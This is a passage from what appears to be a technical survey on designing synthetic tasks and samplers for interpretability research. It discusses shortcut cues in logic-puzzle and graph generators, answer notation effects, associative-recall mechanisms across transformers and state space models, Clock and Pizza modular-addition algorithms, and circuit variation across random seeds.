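However, this comparison is between separate studies that also differ in other ways. A network trained with fixed tokens can store the addition table in its weights and needs no facts in the prompt. Todd and colleagues' sequences have to include facts, which the network can also copy from. A cleaner test would train one architecture twice on sequences of 200 facts, once with a single fixed assignment of tokens and once with a new assignment for each sequence. Even with reassigned tokens, a network could work out from the facts what each token stands for and then build a circle in its later layers.

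Other settings of the generator also affect learning. Todd and colleagues trained five networks from the same seed and varied how often a sequence mixed several groups. Sequences with more groups contain fewer repeated facts, so there is less to copy. Networks trained on more of these sequences had higher training loss, but they tended to do better on queries with nothing to copy and to reach high accuracy sooner.

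Two networks being compared therefore need the same randomisation in training, unless randomisation is the experimental factor. The randomisation also limits which networks the result applies to. A circuit found in a network that could never rely on names may be a poor guide to a language model, which learned from text where names are often informative.

### Randomisation only at test time

Randomising the surface form only at test time can show which cues a trained model depends on, but it doesn't change the weights, so it can't give the model a different mechanism. Saparov and He (2022) used it this way in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, with a generator called PrOntoQA.

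PrOntoQA creates a chain of categories, derives a proof from it and writes both in simple English. A question might state that Fae is a cat, that every cat is a carnivore and that no carnivore is herbivorous, and then ask whether Fae is herbivorous. The rule is always the same: if something belongs to one category, and everything in that category belongs to a second, it belongs to the second too. Only the categories differ between the three versions of the benchmark. The true version uses real categories and relates them correctly. The false version keeps real names but relates them at random, as in "All mammals are cats". The invented version uses words such as "wumpus", which the model can have no prior knowledge about.

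Saparov and He tested several versions of GPT-3, with eight solved examples in each prompt and 400 questions per setting. The best version did much better with true categories than with false or invented ones, and its accuracy with true categories did not drop when proofs grew from three steps to five. It did slightly worse with false categories than with invented ones. The model probably used prior knowledge about animals to skip steps. If Saparov and He had tested only true categories, they would have overestimated how well it could reason from the facts in the prompt.

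Sentence order also affected accuracy, even though it was part of the surface form and didn't change the correct answer. On five-step questions, accuracy fell to chance when the sentences ran in the opposite order to the proof. Saparov and He had to add a distractor to each question, because without one the model could guess almost every answer from a single sentence.

*How to think step-by-step* (2024) later used the same kind of question, drawn from PrOntoQA with invented and false categories, to study the mechanisms behind step-by-step reasoning inside a model. Invented names prevent the model from looking up the answer in what it already knows. But its heads and neurons still developed on ordinary text, so the circuit that handles "wumpus" belongs to a model trained on meaningful names. Training on invented names from the start might produce a different circuit, as the algebra results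 suggest.

Test-time changes are less informative when they go beyond anything in training. After reinforcement learning, Sheng and Fu's main networks averaged 95.8% on new examples from the generator used in training. Accuracy fell to 2.9% when the goal came first and to 0.5% in a test that changed the distractors. The networks had therefore not learned to handle distractors in general from the random ones in training. Low accuracy also limits the circuit analysis, because a network that gets 97% of examples wrong has almost no correct behaviour for a circuit to preserve.

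### The notation of the answer

The surface form includes the way the answer is written, which can matter a lot. In *COGS* (2020), networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. For "Liam held the boy beside a table", the formula refers to the boy as `x _ 3`, because "boy" is word 3, counting from 0. The benchmark also sorts the parts of each formula by these numbers. Renaming the variables consistently would not change the meaning, but a formula is marked correct only if it matches the expected string exactly.

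In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) rewrote the formulas without changing their meaning and trained small networks on each version. In one version they deleted the `x _` before every number. In one test, the object of a sentence is a name, such as "Paula", that appeared in training only on its own. On this test, deleting the prefix raised a transformer's average accuracy over 20 runs from 62.4% to 81.1%. Its overall score rose less, from 81.3% to 83.6%.

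Simpler notation did not always help. An LSTM, an older type of network, improved from 69.0% to 88.1% on a related test when the formulas lost their prefix and brackets, but dropped to 65.4% when they also lost their commas. Its results varied widely between runs, so these figures are uncertain, but they give no reason to think one notation is best for every architecture. Changing the notation could therefore change which of two architectures appears better at the task.

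Many earlier models had scored close to zero on the COGS tests of new sentence structures, which seemed to show that neural networks couldn't combine familiar meanings in new ways. Deleting redundant symbols barely changed these scores, but Wu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the variable names. A sentence with more nested clauses is longer, so its formula needs higher numbers, and some of those numbers had never appeared in training. When Wu and colleagues joined training examples to make longer ones, and made other changes that preserved the meaning, even basic models began to succeed.

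Their revised benchmark, ReCOGS, uses variable numbers that don't depend on word position. This removes an obstacle, but also a cue that had made some parts of the original task artificially easy. ReCOGS remains very difficult for the models they tested.

These changes applied to training as well as testing, since Wu and colleagues tested each network on the notation it had learned. The Lean benchmark also uses one fixed notation, so some components in an AND circuit may handle that notation rather than the logic. Researchers could check this by training a second set of networks on the equivalent `⟨h_p, h_q⟩` form and comparing their circuits with those of the original networks.

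## Checking that the sampling gives no shortcut

Randomising names and notation changes only the surface form of a problem. How the generator samples the underlying structures can still reveal the answer, even when the rules are fixed. For example, if most problems with many rules have the answer "true", a network can do well by estimating the number of rules. Giving both networks in a comparison the same examples doesn't remove this shortcut. One network may learn it while the other learns the rules, and the difference between their circuits would then depend on a quirk of the sampling.

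### One set of rules, two ways of sampling

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, used a family of logic puzzles called SimpleLogic to demonstrate the problem. Each puzzle lists some facts about Alice, some if-then rules and a query. For example, the facts might be that Alice is smart and kind, and the rules might be that anyone smart and kind is happy and that anyone happy is calm. If the query is whether Alice is calm, the answer is "true", because the facts and rules prove that she is. When they don't prove the statement in the query, the answer is "false".

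A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't matter. It has at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and each rule has one to three conditions. The depth of a true query is the number of rules chained together in its shortest proof, and ranges from 0 to 6. False queries have a similar measure, based on how far a search must go before it fails.

Drawing uniformly from all possible puzzles would give almost no variety, because over 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two other samplers. Rule-Priority (RP) sets how many facts and rules to include, draws them at random and then computes the answer. Label-Priority (LP) first assigns which adjectives are true of Alice, then draws facts and rules consistent with that assignment. Both samplers can produce every puzzle in SimpleLogic, and a given puzzle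 has the same answer under both, so they differ only in how often each puzzle appears.

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer language model, on puzzles from each sampler and tested it on new puzzles from both. They also trained it on a mixture. The last row of the table uses LP*, a slightly altered version of LP in which queries tend to have more alternative proofs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
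|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| RP | LP | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| LP | LP | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| LP | RP | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| RP and LP | RP and LP | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| RP and LP | LP* | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

A network that had learned the rules would score well in every row. BERT scored well only when the training and test puzzles came from the same sampler. Even when it was trained on both samplers, its score fell after a small change to one of them.

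Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer after the first applied one round of rules, and this version solved every puzzle up to depth 10. BERT's architecture can therefore represent the correct method, but training on random puzzles didn't produce it.

### How the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule can make a query provable but can never undo an existing proof, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more true answers under any ordinary sampler. In the RP data, 49.9% of queries were true in puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% in puzzles with 80. The LP data show a similar trend with a different shape, so a guess based on the number of rules and tuned to one sampler is less reliable on the other.

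To test whether BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues discarded RP puzzles until half the queries were true for each number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the network trained on ordinary RP data scored 95.5% on ordinary puzzles but 88.3% on the balanced ones. A network trained on balanced data scored 94.4% on balanced puzzles. It also did better than the first network on ordinary RP puzzles (97.0% against 95.5%) and on LP puzzles (68.1% against 57.3%).

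The first network's drop of 7.2 points on the balanced puzzles seems to be weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues claim when they argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain it. The second network also did worse on these puzzles, by 2.6 points, although the number of rules had not predicted the answer in most of its training data. The balanced puzzles may be harder, since they include more false queries with many rules to search through. The rest of the drop, and the better transfer to LP, still suggest that the first network used the number of rules as a cue.

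### Why filtering becomes expensive

Removing a cue by discarding examples requires many extra draws. Suppose a share $p$ of the puzzles with some property have the same answer. To get a balanced set of the original size, half of it must come from the rarer answer, so the generator has to draw

$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many puzzles. Among RP puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% of queries are true, which makes $k$ about 5.5.

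Other features also predict the answer. A rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one, so puzzles with longer rules have fewer true queries. Zhang and colleagues measured rule length as the average number of conditions per rule, counting each fact as a rule of length one. Among puzzles with 15 facts and an average between 2.65 and 2.75, 97.5% of queries are true and $k$ is 20. Among those that also have exactly 58 rules, the figures rise to 99.1% and 55.6.

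Each figure covers only one combination of values, and other combinations may be more lopsided. Balancing only the number of rules, up to 80, took ten times as many draws and 20 hours on a 40-core processor. Extending the range to 110 rules would have taken more than 100 times as many draws. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify and remove every such feature from the training data.

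### Replications and a change of target

These results come from one early model and provide little evidence of how well current systems solve such puzzles. But the correlation between rules and answers is a property of the data, so it would be there for any network. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the experiment with BERT in *Reasoning in Transformers* and found the same pattern. Averaged over all depths, accuracy was 98.5% when BERT was trained and tested on RP, 84.7% when it was trained on RP and tested on LP, and 75.0% when it was trained on LP and tested on RP.

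They then trained BART, a text-generating model of similar size, to write a whole proof before its answer, but this didn't remove the shortcuts. Average accuracy was still 75.2% when the model was trained on RP and tested on LP, and only 84.5% when it was tested on RP itself. The model trained on LP answered "false" too often on deeper puzzles, probably because false queries were more common at greater depths in the data.

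A second version of BART chose only the next rule to apply. A separate program applied it, updated the facts and returned the new puzzle to the network. Average accuracy was above 99.8% for every pairing of training and test sets. The number of rules helps a network guess whether a query is true, but it doesn't identify which rule applies next. The Lean benchmark may have a similar advantage over true-or-false questions because its targets are exact proof lines. But whole-proof training failed, which is a reason to test this before relying on it.

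### Building graphs that block the shortcut

A generator can construct each problem so that the known cues don't help, instead of filtering finished problems. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues took this approach in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), using graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by arrows, that contain no loops. The network receives the arrows in random order, along with a start and a goal, and must name the next vertex on a path between them. With the arrows 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the next step from 8 towards 6 is 3.

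Finding a path from start to goal is also a simple form of proof search. Each arrow can stand for a rule such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and the path is then a proof.

Saparov and colleagues measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the network must search from the start to find the goal. If $P$ is the path to the goal and $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ are the other paths from the start that share no later vertex with it, the lookahead is

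$$L = \min\{|P|, \max_i |S_i|\}$$

where the bars give a path's length in steps. In the example, the correct path (8→3→6) and the wrong one (8→4→1) both have two steps, so the lookahead is 2.

Their naive generator puts the vertices in a line and gives each one arrows from one to four earlier vertices, or fewer if not enough exist. It then picks a random start and goal, and tries again if no path connects them. Most of these graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and values above 6 almost never occur. A network can therefore score well without learning to search at larger lookaheads.

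The balanced generator starts from the lookahead instead:

1. It draws a chain of $L$ arrows from the start to the goal.
2. It adds one or more false branches from the start, each $L$ or $L+1$ arrows long, so that a wrong path doesn't end early.
3. It adds a chain of random length that leads into the start. Without this chain, the start would be the only vertex with no incoming arrow.
4. It adds further vertices with random connections, favouring vertices that already have many. Otherwise nearly every vertex would have exactly one incoming arrow, and a network could exploit that regularity.
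5. It shuffles the vertex numbers, so that they carry no information about position.

Training data from this generator contain every lookahead in equal proportion. Saparov and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers on 883 million graphs of up to 41 vertices from each generator. In the conference version of the paper (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), the network trained on naive graphs scored 99% on new naive graphs. On balanced graphs, it scored 93% at a lookahead of 4 but only 26% at 5. Saparov and colleagues attribute the drop to the rarity of such graphs in training, so it may reflect too few examples more than a learned shortcut.

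The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on both kinds. It also did well on a third kind, in which chains of equal length spread out from the start. Success on graphs from several samplers is better evidence of a general method than success on balanced graphs alone, because a cue the researchers overlooked in one sampler would be less likely to work in the others.

### What the search networks computed

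To identify the method, Saparov and colleagues traced how information moved through the networks trained on balanced graphs. For each input, they changed one attention weight at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then altered vertex numbers and positions in the input to find what information each important attention step depended on. Finally, they linked these steps from the first layer to the last to reconstruct the computation for that input.

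The networks appeared to search from every vertex at once. Each vertex's activity stores a set of vertices reachable from it. In each layer, attention combines this set with the set stored at a vertex on the edge of the first set. If vertex 1 can reach 3 and vertex 3 can reach 5, combining their sets shows that 1 can reach 5. The reachable distance can double at each layer, so six layers could in principle cover 64 steps.

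Saparov and colleagues analysed 2,000 new graphs and found an unbroken chain of these merging steps for almost all of them. They didn't find the algorithm when they ran the same analysis on an untrained network. This control was needed because the method searches so many attention weights that it might have found merging steps in any network. However, the analysis discards attention steps that don't fit the expected types, so the networks may also have used shortcuts on some inputs, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge.

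The learned algorithm also fell short of the ideal one. Many steps didn't merge the largest sets available, and nothing in training rewarded doing so. A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 scored 96% at lookahead 14, 84% at 15 and about 50% from 17 onwards. The training distribution can still limit a circuit that implements a general method.

Even with a good sampler, a network may not learn the task. Among eight-layer networks of fixed width trained with 14 random seeds, fewer learned it as the graphs grew. Larger networks didn't learn it more reliably.

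The right sampler may also depend on the architecture. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies the related problem of deciding whether two vertices are connected. It proves that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve this problem for graphs of diameter up to $3^L$, where the diameter is the length of the longest shortest path between any two vertices. Graphs within this limit push training towards the exact algorithm, while graphs with larger diameters push it towards a heuristic based on how many connections each vertex has. In experiments, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm when the training data was restricted to graphs within the limit.

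This makes it harder to compare networks of different depths. A graph of diameter 20 exceeds the limit for two layers (9) but not for three (27). Trained on the same graphs, the two-layer network could therefore learn a shortcut while the three-layer network learns the algorithm. Their circuits would then differ because of depth and sampling together, not depth alone.

### Shared cues in the Lean circuits

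Sheng and Fu looked for shared cues in their Lean networks by testing circuits on tasks other than the ones they came from. For each compositional task, they combined the circuits of its atomic parts, such as AND and OR-L for AND-OR, and ablated everything else. They repeated the test with circuits from the wrong atomic tasks, chosen to have low overlap with the correct ones, and again with random components matched for number, layer and type.

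The table shows the share of correct predictions that stayed correct, averaged over the five compositional tasks and three seeds. Core circuits are small sets of components selected because they preserve the answer. Support graphs also include the surrounding components that carry information in and out. Pruning graphs are the smallest tested circuits that keep the loss within a set limit.

| Circuit | Network | Correct atomic tasks | Wrong atomic tasks | Random |
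|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Dense | 0.926 | 0.774 | 0.298 |
| Core | 75% sparse | 0.920 | 0.722 | 0.332 |
| Support | Dense | 0.859 | 0.719 | 0.110 |
| Support | 75% sparse | 0.884 | 0.680 | 0.095 |
| Pruning | Dense | 0.937 | 0.893 | 0.133 |
| Pruning | 75% sparse | 0.956 | 0.830 | 0.092 |

In the dense network, core circuits from the correct tasks preserved 0.152 more of the predictions than those from the wrong tasks. Both sets came from the same network by the same method, so this gap is evidence that the circuits contain something specific to the rules the task needs. The evidence would be stronger if the two sets were also equal in size, since a larger set leaves more of the network intact. Sheng and Fu report matching size only for the random sets.

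The gap between circuits from the wrong tasks and random components was much larger, at 0.476. It accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement over random components, and for about 95% with the dense network's pruning graphs. Most of what these circuits preserve is therefore common to several tasks. Sheng and Fu suggest that shared format cues contribute, which is consistent with their networks failing almost completely on new formats.

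However, shared components aren't necessarily shortcuts. A circuit from the wrong task could preserve the ability to match hypotheses to propositions, which every task needs, as well as the mechanism for writing `exact`, and the controls can't separate the two. A more specific test would keep the goal and the useful hypotheses the same, change one suspected format cue, and measure how much each set of components still preserves.

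Comparing the correct circuits only with random components would have overstated the evidence that they implement the right rules. The correct circuits beat the random ones by 0.628, but almost any circuit extracted for a related task should also beat random ones, because removing most of a network at random is likely to break any chain of components that depend on each other.

The sampling of the compositional tasks may also allow a shortcut. In AND-OR, no hypothesis ever proves `r`, so the answer to `(p ∧ q) ∨ r` always begins with `exact Or.inl (And.intro`. A network can write this opening from the shape of the goal, without checking which side has a proof. OR-L and OR-R require this check because they share the same goal. AND-OR would require it too if it included examples in which only `r` has a proof. Without such examples, an AND-OR circuit may lack the components for choosing a side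 because the task never requires them.

### A check with counts alone

Researchers can check for shortcuts before training a large network. They generate a sample of problems and fit a simple classifier using only features that shouldn't determine the answer, such as the number of rules, the number of facts and the total length. If the classifier beats chance on new problems, the sampling offers a shortcut.

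Suppose a generator produces 1,000 test problems, half of them true. A classifier fitted to a separate sample has learned to answer "false" for problems with up to 40 rules and "true" for the rest. These invented figures show how it would do:

| Number of rules | True | False | Classifier's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 75 | 225 | False | 225 |
| 21–40 | 135 | 165 | False | 165 |
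| 41 or more | 290 | 110 | True | 290 |

The classifier gets 680 of the 1,000 problems right (68%) without reading any of the rules. Guessing would get 50% on average, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. Keeping 150, 150 and 200 problems from the three rows, half of them true in each, would remove the cue and preserve the spread of sizes. It would also discard half the data, which matches the formula for $k$, since $p$ is 0.75 in the first row and $k$ is therefore 2.

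For tasks with more than two answers, chance is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In a proof, it is better to run the check separately for each choice, such as `Or.inl` or `Or.inr`, and for each goal shape. On AND-OR as Sheng and Fu define it, the choice is always `Or.inl`, so a classifier would predict it perfectly, but so would always giving the most common answer. A choice that never varies therefore needs attention even when the classifier doesn't beat chance.

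The classifier should also receive several features together, since a combination can predict the answer much better than any single feature. Even then, the check can't prove that no shortcut exists, because a score at chance rules out only the features and patterns that the classifier can use. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that reasoning systems should have to be correct on every valid input, because good average performance on a few distributions doesn't guarantee good performance on another.

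The same classifier can help test a trained network. In the example, counting rules gives the right answer on 680 problems and the wrong one on 320. A network that scored 98% on the first group and 73% on the second would have an overall accuracy of 90%, which would hide the difference. If the two groups are equally deep, the gap would suggest that the network relies partly on the number of rules. Researchers could then extract a circuit using only the 320 problems, where a network that only counted rules would get every answer wrong.

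## Changing the architecture or the seed while the task stays fixed

Once a generator passes checks like these, researchers can use it to compare networks that differ in architecture, or only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Comparing seeds shows how much of a difference between architectures could be ordinary variation between training runs.

### Associative recall in seven architectures

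In a transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier token, so the computation needed to process a text grows with the square of its length. A state space model (SSM) reads the tokens in order and updates a fixed-size summary, its state, after each one. This takes less computation for long texts, but any information used later has to fit into the state. SSMs often do worse than transformers at retrieving a detail from earlier in the text.

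Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, compared the two kinds of model on associative recall, a task that architecture researchers use as a small stand-in for retrieval in language models. In the sequence `A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C`, the letters are keys and the numbers are values. The last `C` is a query, and the answer is 3 because 3 followed `C` earlier. Each example in the study had 32 random pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Every pairing was equally likely, so memorising which value tends to follow which key would not help a network.

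One study trained two-layer networks of seven architectures on about 100,000 examples each. It tried five widths and a range of learning rates for every architecture, and analysed the best run at each width. The main measure was the probability a network assigned to the correct answer.

To find where each network stored the link between key and value, they replaced the relevant key in the list, which made the query almost unanswerable. They then restored the original activity at one position, just before the second layer, and checked whether the answer came back. Each position points to a different mechanism:

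- If restoring the value's position works, the first layer has already attached the key to its value. The second layer then finds the matching key and copies the value. This two-step method is called induction.
- If restoring the query's position works, the first layer has already carried the answer to the end of the sequence. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval.
- If restoring the key's position works, the second layer does the retrieval on its own.

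The table gives the probability of the correct answer at the largest width.

| Architecture | Original | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
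| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

Based, which alternates a simple local operation with a more efficient form of attention, used the same method as the transformer. Mamba and DeltaNet did nearly as well by direct retrieval. The other two architectures, H3 and BaseConv, stayed below 10% at every width.

A second experiment supports this reading. Induction as defined here needs two layers, so networks that depend on it should fail with one. With one layer, Attention and Based did fail, but Mamba's accuracy rose from 91.25% to 96.25%.

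Arora and colleagues report no repeated seeds, but their results at different widths give some idea of how much the runs vary. DeltaNet scored 85.3% at width 64, 55.5% at width 128 and 84.8% at width 256. There is no obvious reason for the drop at width 128, so the 5.5-point gap between Mamba and DeltaNet in the table is weak evidence that Mamba is better. The location of the stored link is more consistent across widths. Restoring the value's position recovered the answer at every width where attention learned the task, but never for Mamba. The Mamba network of width 32 did differ from the wider ones, though, retrieving the answer in its second layer rather than its first.

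An architecture also combines several design choices. When Arora and colleagues removed the transformer's position embeddings, which mark each token's place in the sequence, its accuracy at the largest width fell from 100% to 5.6%. Attention alone therefore doesn't explain the transformer's success.

### What Mamba's short convolution does

Researchers can attribute differences between models more specifically when they change only one component of an architecture. Before each SSM step, Mamba applies a short convolution, which mixes a token's activity with that of the three tokens before it, using the same weights whatever the tokens are. Arora and colleagues trained versions of Mamba with shorter convolutions or none.

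Mamba learned recall when its convolution covered at least two tokens, and failed when it covered only one or was missing. A convolution must cover at least two tokens to combine a value with the key just before it. Based also failed with a long convolution in place of its short one. At least in these training runs, both architectures needed the short convolution to learn the task.

They then restored the output of the convolution alone. Ten of the Mamba networks had learned the task to some degree, and in nine of them the first layer's convolution had moved the key's information to the position of the *next* key. In `A 2 C 3`, the link between `A` and 2 would be stored at `C`. The SSM step then retrieved it from there. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform induction, since it links the key to its value before retrieving the value, but does both within one layer.

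The earlier intervention could not show this because it restored activity only between layers. At that level of detail, Mamba seemed to have no separate step for linking keys to values. The finer intervention revealed the step in a different component and at an unexpected position. A reported difference between two architectures can therefore depend on how finely the researcher divides them into parts.

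### Recall from a tree

In associative recall, the value always comes right after its key, so a network can link them by position alone. Ordinary language is less regular. A reader has to use sentence structure to tell who ate the chicken in "John had chicken and Mary had pork".

Arora and colleagues designed a second task, Associative Treecall, to test this. A random grammar generates nested phrases, and the last token of each phrase is the "parent" of the others. Given a query token, the model must produce its parent, which may be several positions away.

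Most architectures used the same method as before. Attention and Based stored the link at the value, and so did BaseConv, which had failed at ordinary recall. Mamba again used direct retrieval, and it matched or beat every other architecture at every width.

Removing Mamba's short convolution made Mamba fail the other task, but on this one Mamba switched mechanism instead. At the largest width, the altered Mamba still gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for the complete Based model. Restoring the value's position now recovered most of the altered Mamba's performance, which means it had learned two-layer induction, like a transformer.

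The tree task leaves room for memorisation. All the networks learned from a single grammar, which makes some pairings more common than others, and they could often guess the answer even after the key had been replaced. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues kept some pairings out of training. The largest transformer scored 95.6% on familiar pairings and 68.1% on the new ones. The interventions had largely the same results for both sets, so the networks seem to use the same mechanism on new pairings, but less reliably.

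### Two ways to add on a circle

Architectures may also differ when every network gets every answer right. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. Each number had its own fixed token, unlike the reassigned tokens in Todd and colleagues' algebra task. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points around a circle, and Zhong and colleagues identified two ways of using the circle to add.

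A clock face, where hours add modulo 12, can illustrate both. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1. A network stores each point as a pair of coordinates, and to add angles it has to multiply coordinates together:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

Attention can do this multiplication because it multiplies one quantity computed from the tokens by another.

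The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, at a distance of 0.26 from the centre and an angle of 15°. Now take 5 and 8, which also add up to 1. Their midpoint is at a distance of 0.71 and an angle of 195°, on the opposite side of the centre but on the same line. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line, and each other answer has a line of its own. Doubling the angle gives the answer from either side, since 15° becomes 30° and 195° becomes 390°. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which are easy for its MLP neurons to compute:

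$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

The Pizza algorithm can't distinguish between pairs of opposite numbers, because they all have their midpoint at the centre of the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

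### Moving a network from one to the other

The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer $c$:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Here $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers. Both scores are highest at the correct answer, but the Pizza score also depends on the distance between the two inputs. On the clock face, the Pizza algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.71 for 5 + 8, while the Clock algorithm gives it 1 for both.

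Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance. They group the input pairs by their difference $a-b$, measure how much the correct answer's score varies within each group, and divide the average of these variations by the variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the distance between the inputs explains most of the variation, as in Pizza. Values above about 0.4 are typical of Clock. A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how the output responds to small changes in each input. It is close to 1 for Pizza, which begins by averaging the inputs, and lower for Clock, which multiplies them.

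The experimental factor was the attention rate $\alpha$, which mixes the network's own attention pattern $M$ with a constant pattern $J$ that treats all tokens alike:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the network is an ordinary transformer, and at $\alpha = 0$ its attention can't respond to the input. Their example network with constant attention had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and a symmetricity of 0.99, while the ordinary transformer had 0.85 and 0.33. When they trained many networks with random values of $\alpha$, they found a sharp transition from Pizza to Clock as $\alpha$ rose. Wider networks needed a higher $\alpha$ to become Clocks.

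Varying $\alpha$ is a good example of the design because it changes one part of the network and leaves the task unchanged. But $\alpha$ only makes some outcomes more likely than others. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues obtained a very wide network with ordinary attention that was a Pizza by both measures.

The transition also describes only the 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers that passed their strict test for circular embeddings, because they left the rest out of the main analysis. If the attention rate also affects which networks learn circles, the analysis compares differently selected groups of networks across settings. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, citing Zhong and colleagues among them.

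### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the networks have more in common than this. The papers have the same two lead authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe Clock and Pizza as versions of one general method. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. They found that neurons narrow down the answer in a similar, less exact way. Each neuron is active for a set of answers spread around the circle, and neurons with different spacings rule out different wrong answers. This held for transformers with either kind of attention and for networks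 made only of MLP layers.

This claim is compatible with the earlier one, because McCracken and colleagues accept that the details of the computation may differ between a Clock and a Pizza. They compare this to two programmers writing the same search algorithm with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the details match too. They examined the activity entering the MLP, just after attention. All pairs with the same sum would sit at one point on a circle if the network had already added the angles, whereas the pairs would fill a disc if it had averaged the inputs. They found almost the same disc in one Clock and one Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published.

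They also trained hundreds of new networks from different seeds and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most strongly, which gave them a distribution for each architecture. The distributions for constant and ordinary attention were only 0.02 apart, while each was about 0.1 from the distribution for a simpler network that adds the embeddings directly and has no attention. The small difference between the two kinds of attention was still statistically significant.

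Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the scores the networks gave to answers, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues relied mainly on activity in the first layer. The later work is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary attention adds the angles before the MLP, especially because it includes one of the original Clock networks. But a shared disc in the first layer doesn't by itself explain why the outputs of the original networks depended so differently on the distance between the inputs. It seems safest to say that the attention rate changes how the scores behave, and to leave open whether that amounts to a different algorithm.

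Both groups did find that a network without attention behaves very differently when it receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that its first layer then keeps the two inputs separate, which gives a doughnut-shaped surface (a torus) instead of a disc.

### Thirty networks that differ only in seed

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a circuit varies when only the seed changes, which neither the recall study nor the original Clock and Pizza study did. It used 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, with six hidden units each. The task was parity, so after each binary digit the network had to output whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy.

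He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that carries the parity. They let a network read three digits, replaced the activity of some units with the activity those units had after three other digits, and then let the network read three more. Suppose the network reads 110, the replacement activity comes from 100, and the last three digits are 010. The network's own input contains three 1s, so the correct answer is "odd". If the replaced units carry the parity, the network will instead output "even", because 100 and 010 together contain two 1s.

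There are only 512 combinations of digits, so He and colleagues could calculate the success rate of every set of units exactly. They defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90% of the time. Circuit size was two units in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in one.

The architecture, task and measurement were the same throughout, and the exact calculation leaves no sampling error, so these differences come from the training runs. If a researcher picked two of these networks at random, their circuits would differ in size about half the time. A researcher comparing architectures who trained only one network for each could easily attribute such a difference to the architecture.

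Some of this variation comes from the threshold. If a set of two units succeeds 91% of the time, the circuit size is two, but if it succeeds 89% of the time, the network needs a larger set. He and colleagues saw one network's circuit shrink from four units to three between two training checkpoints, when its best set of three crossed the threshold. Reporting the best success rate for each size would show whether two networks differ substantially or fall just on either side of the threshold.

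### The same test in GPT-2

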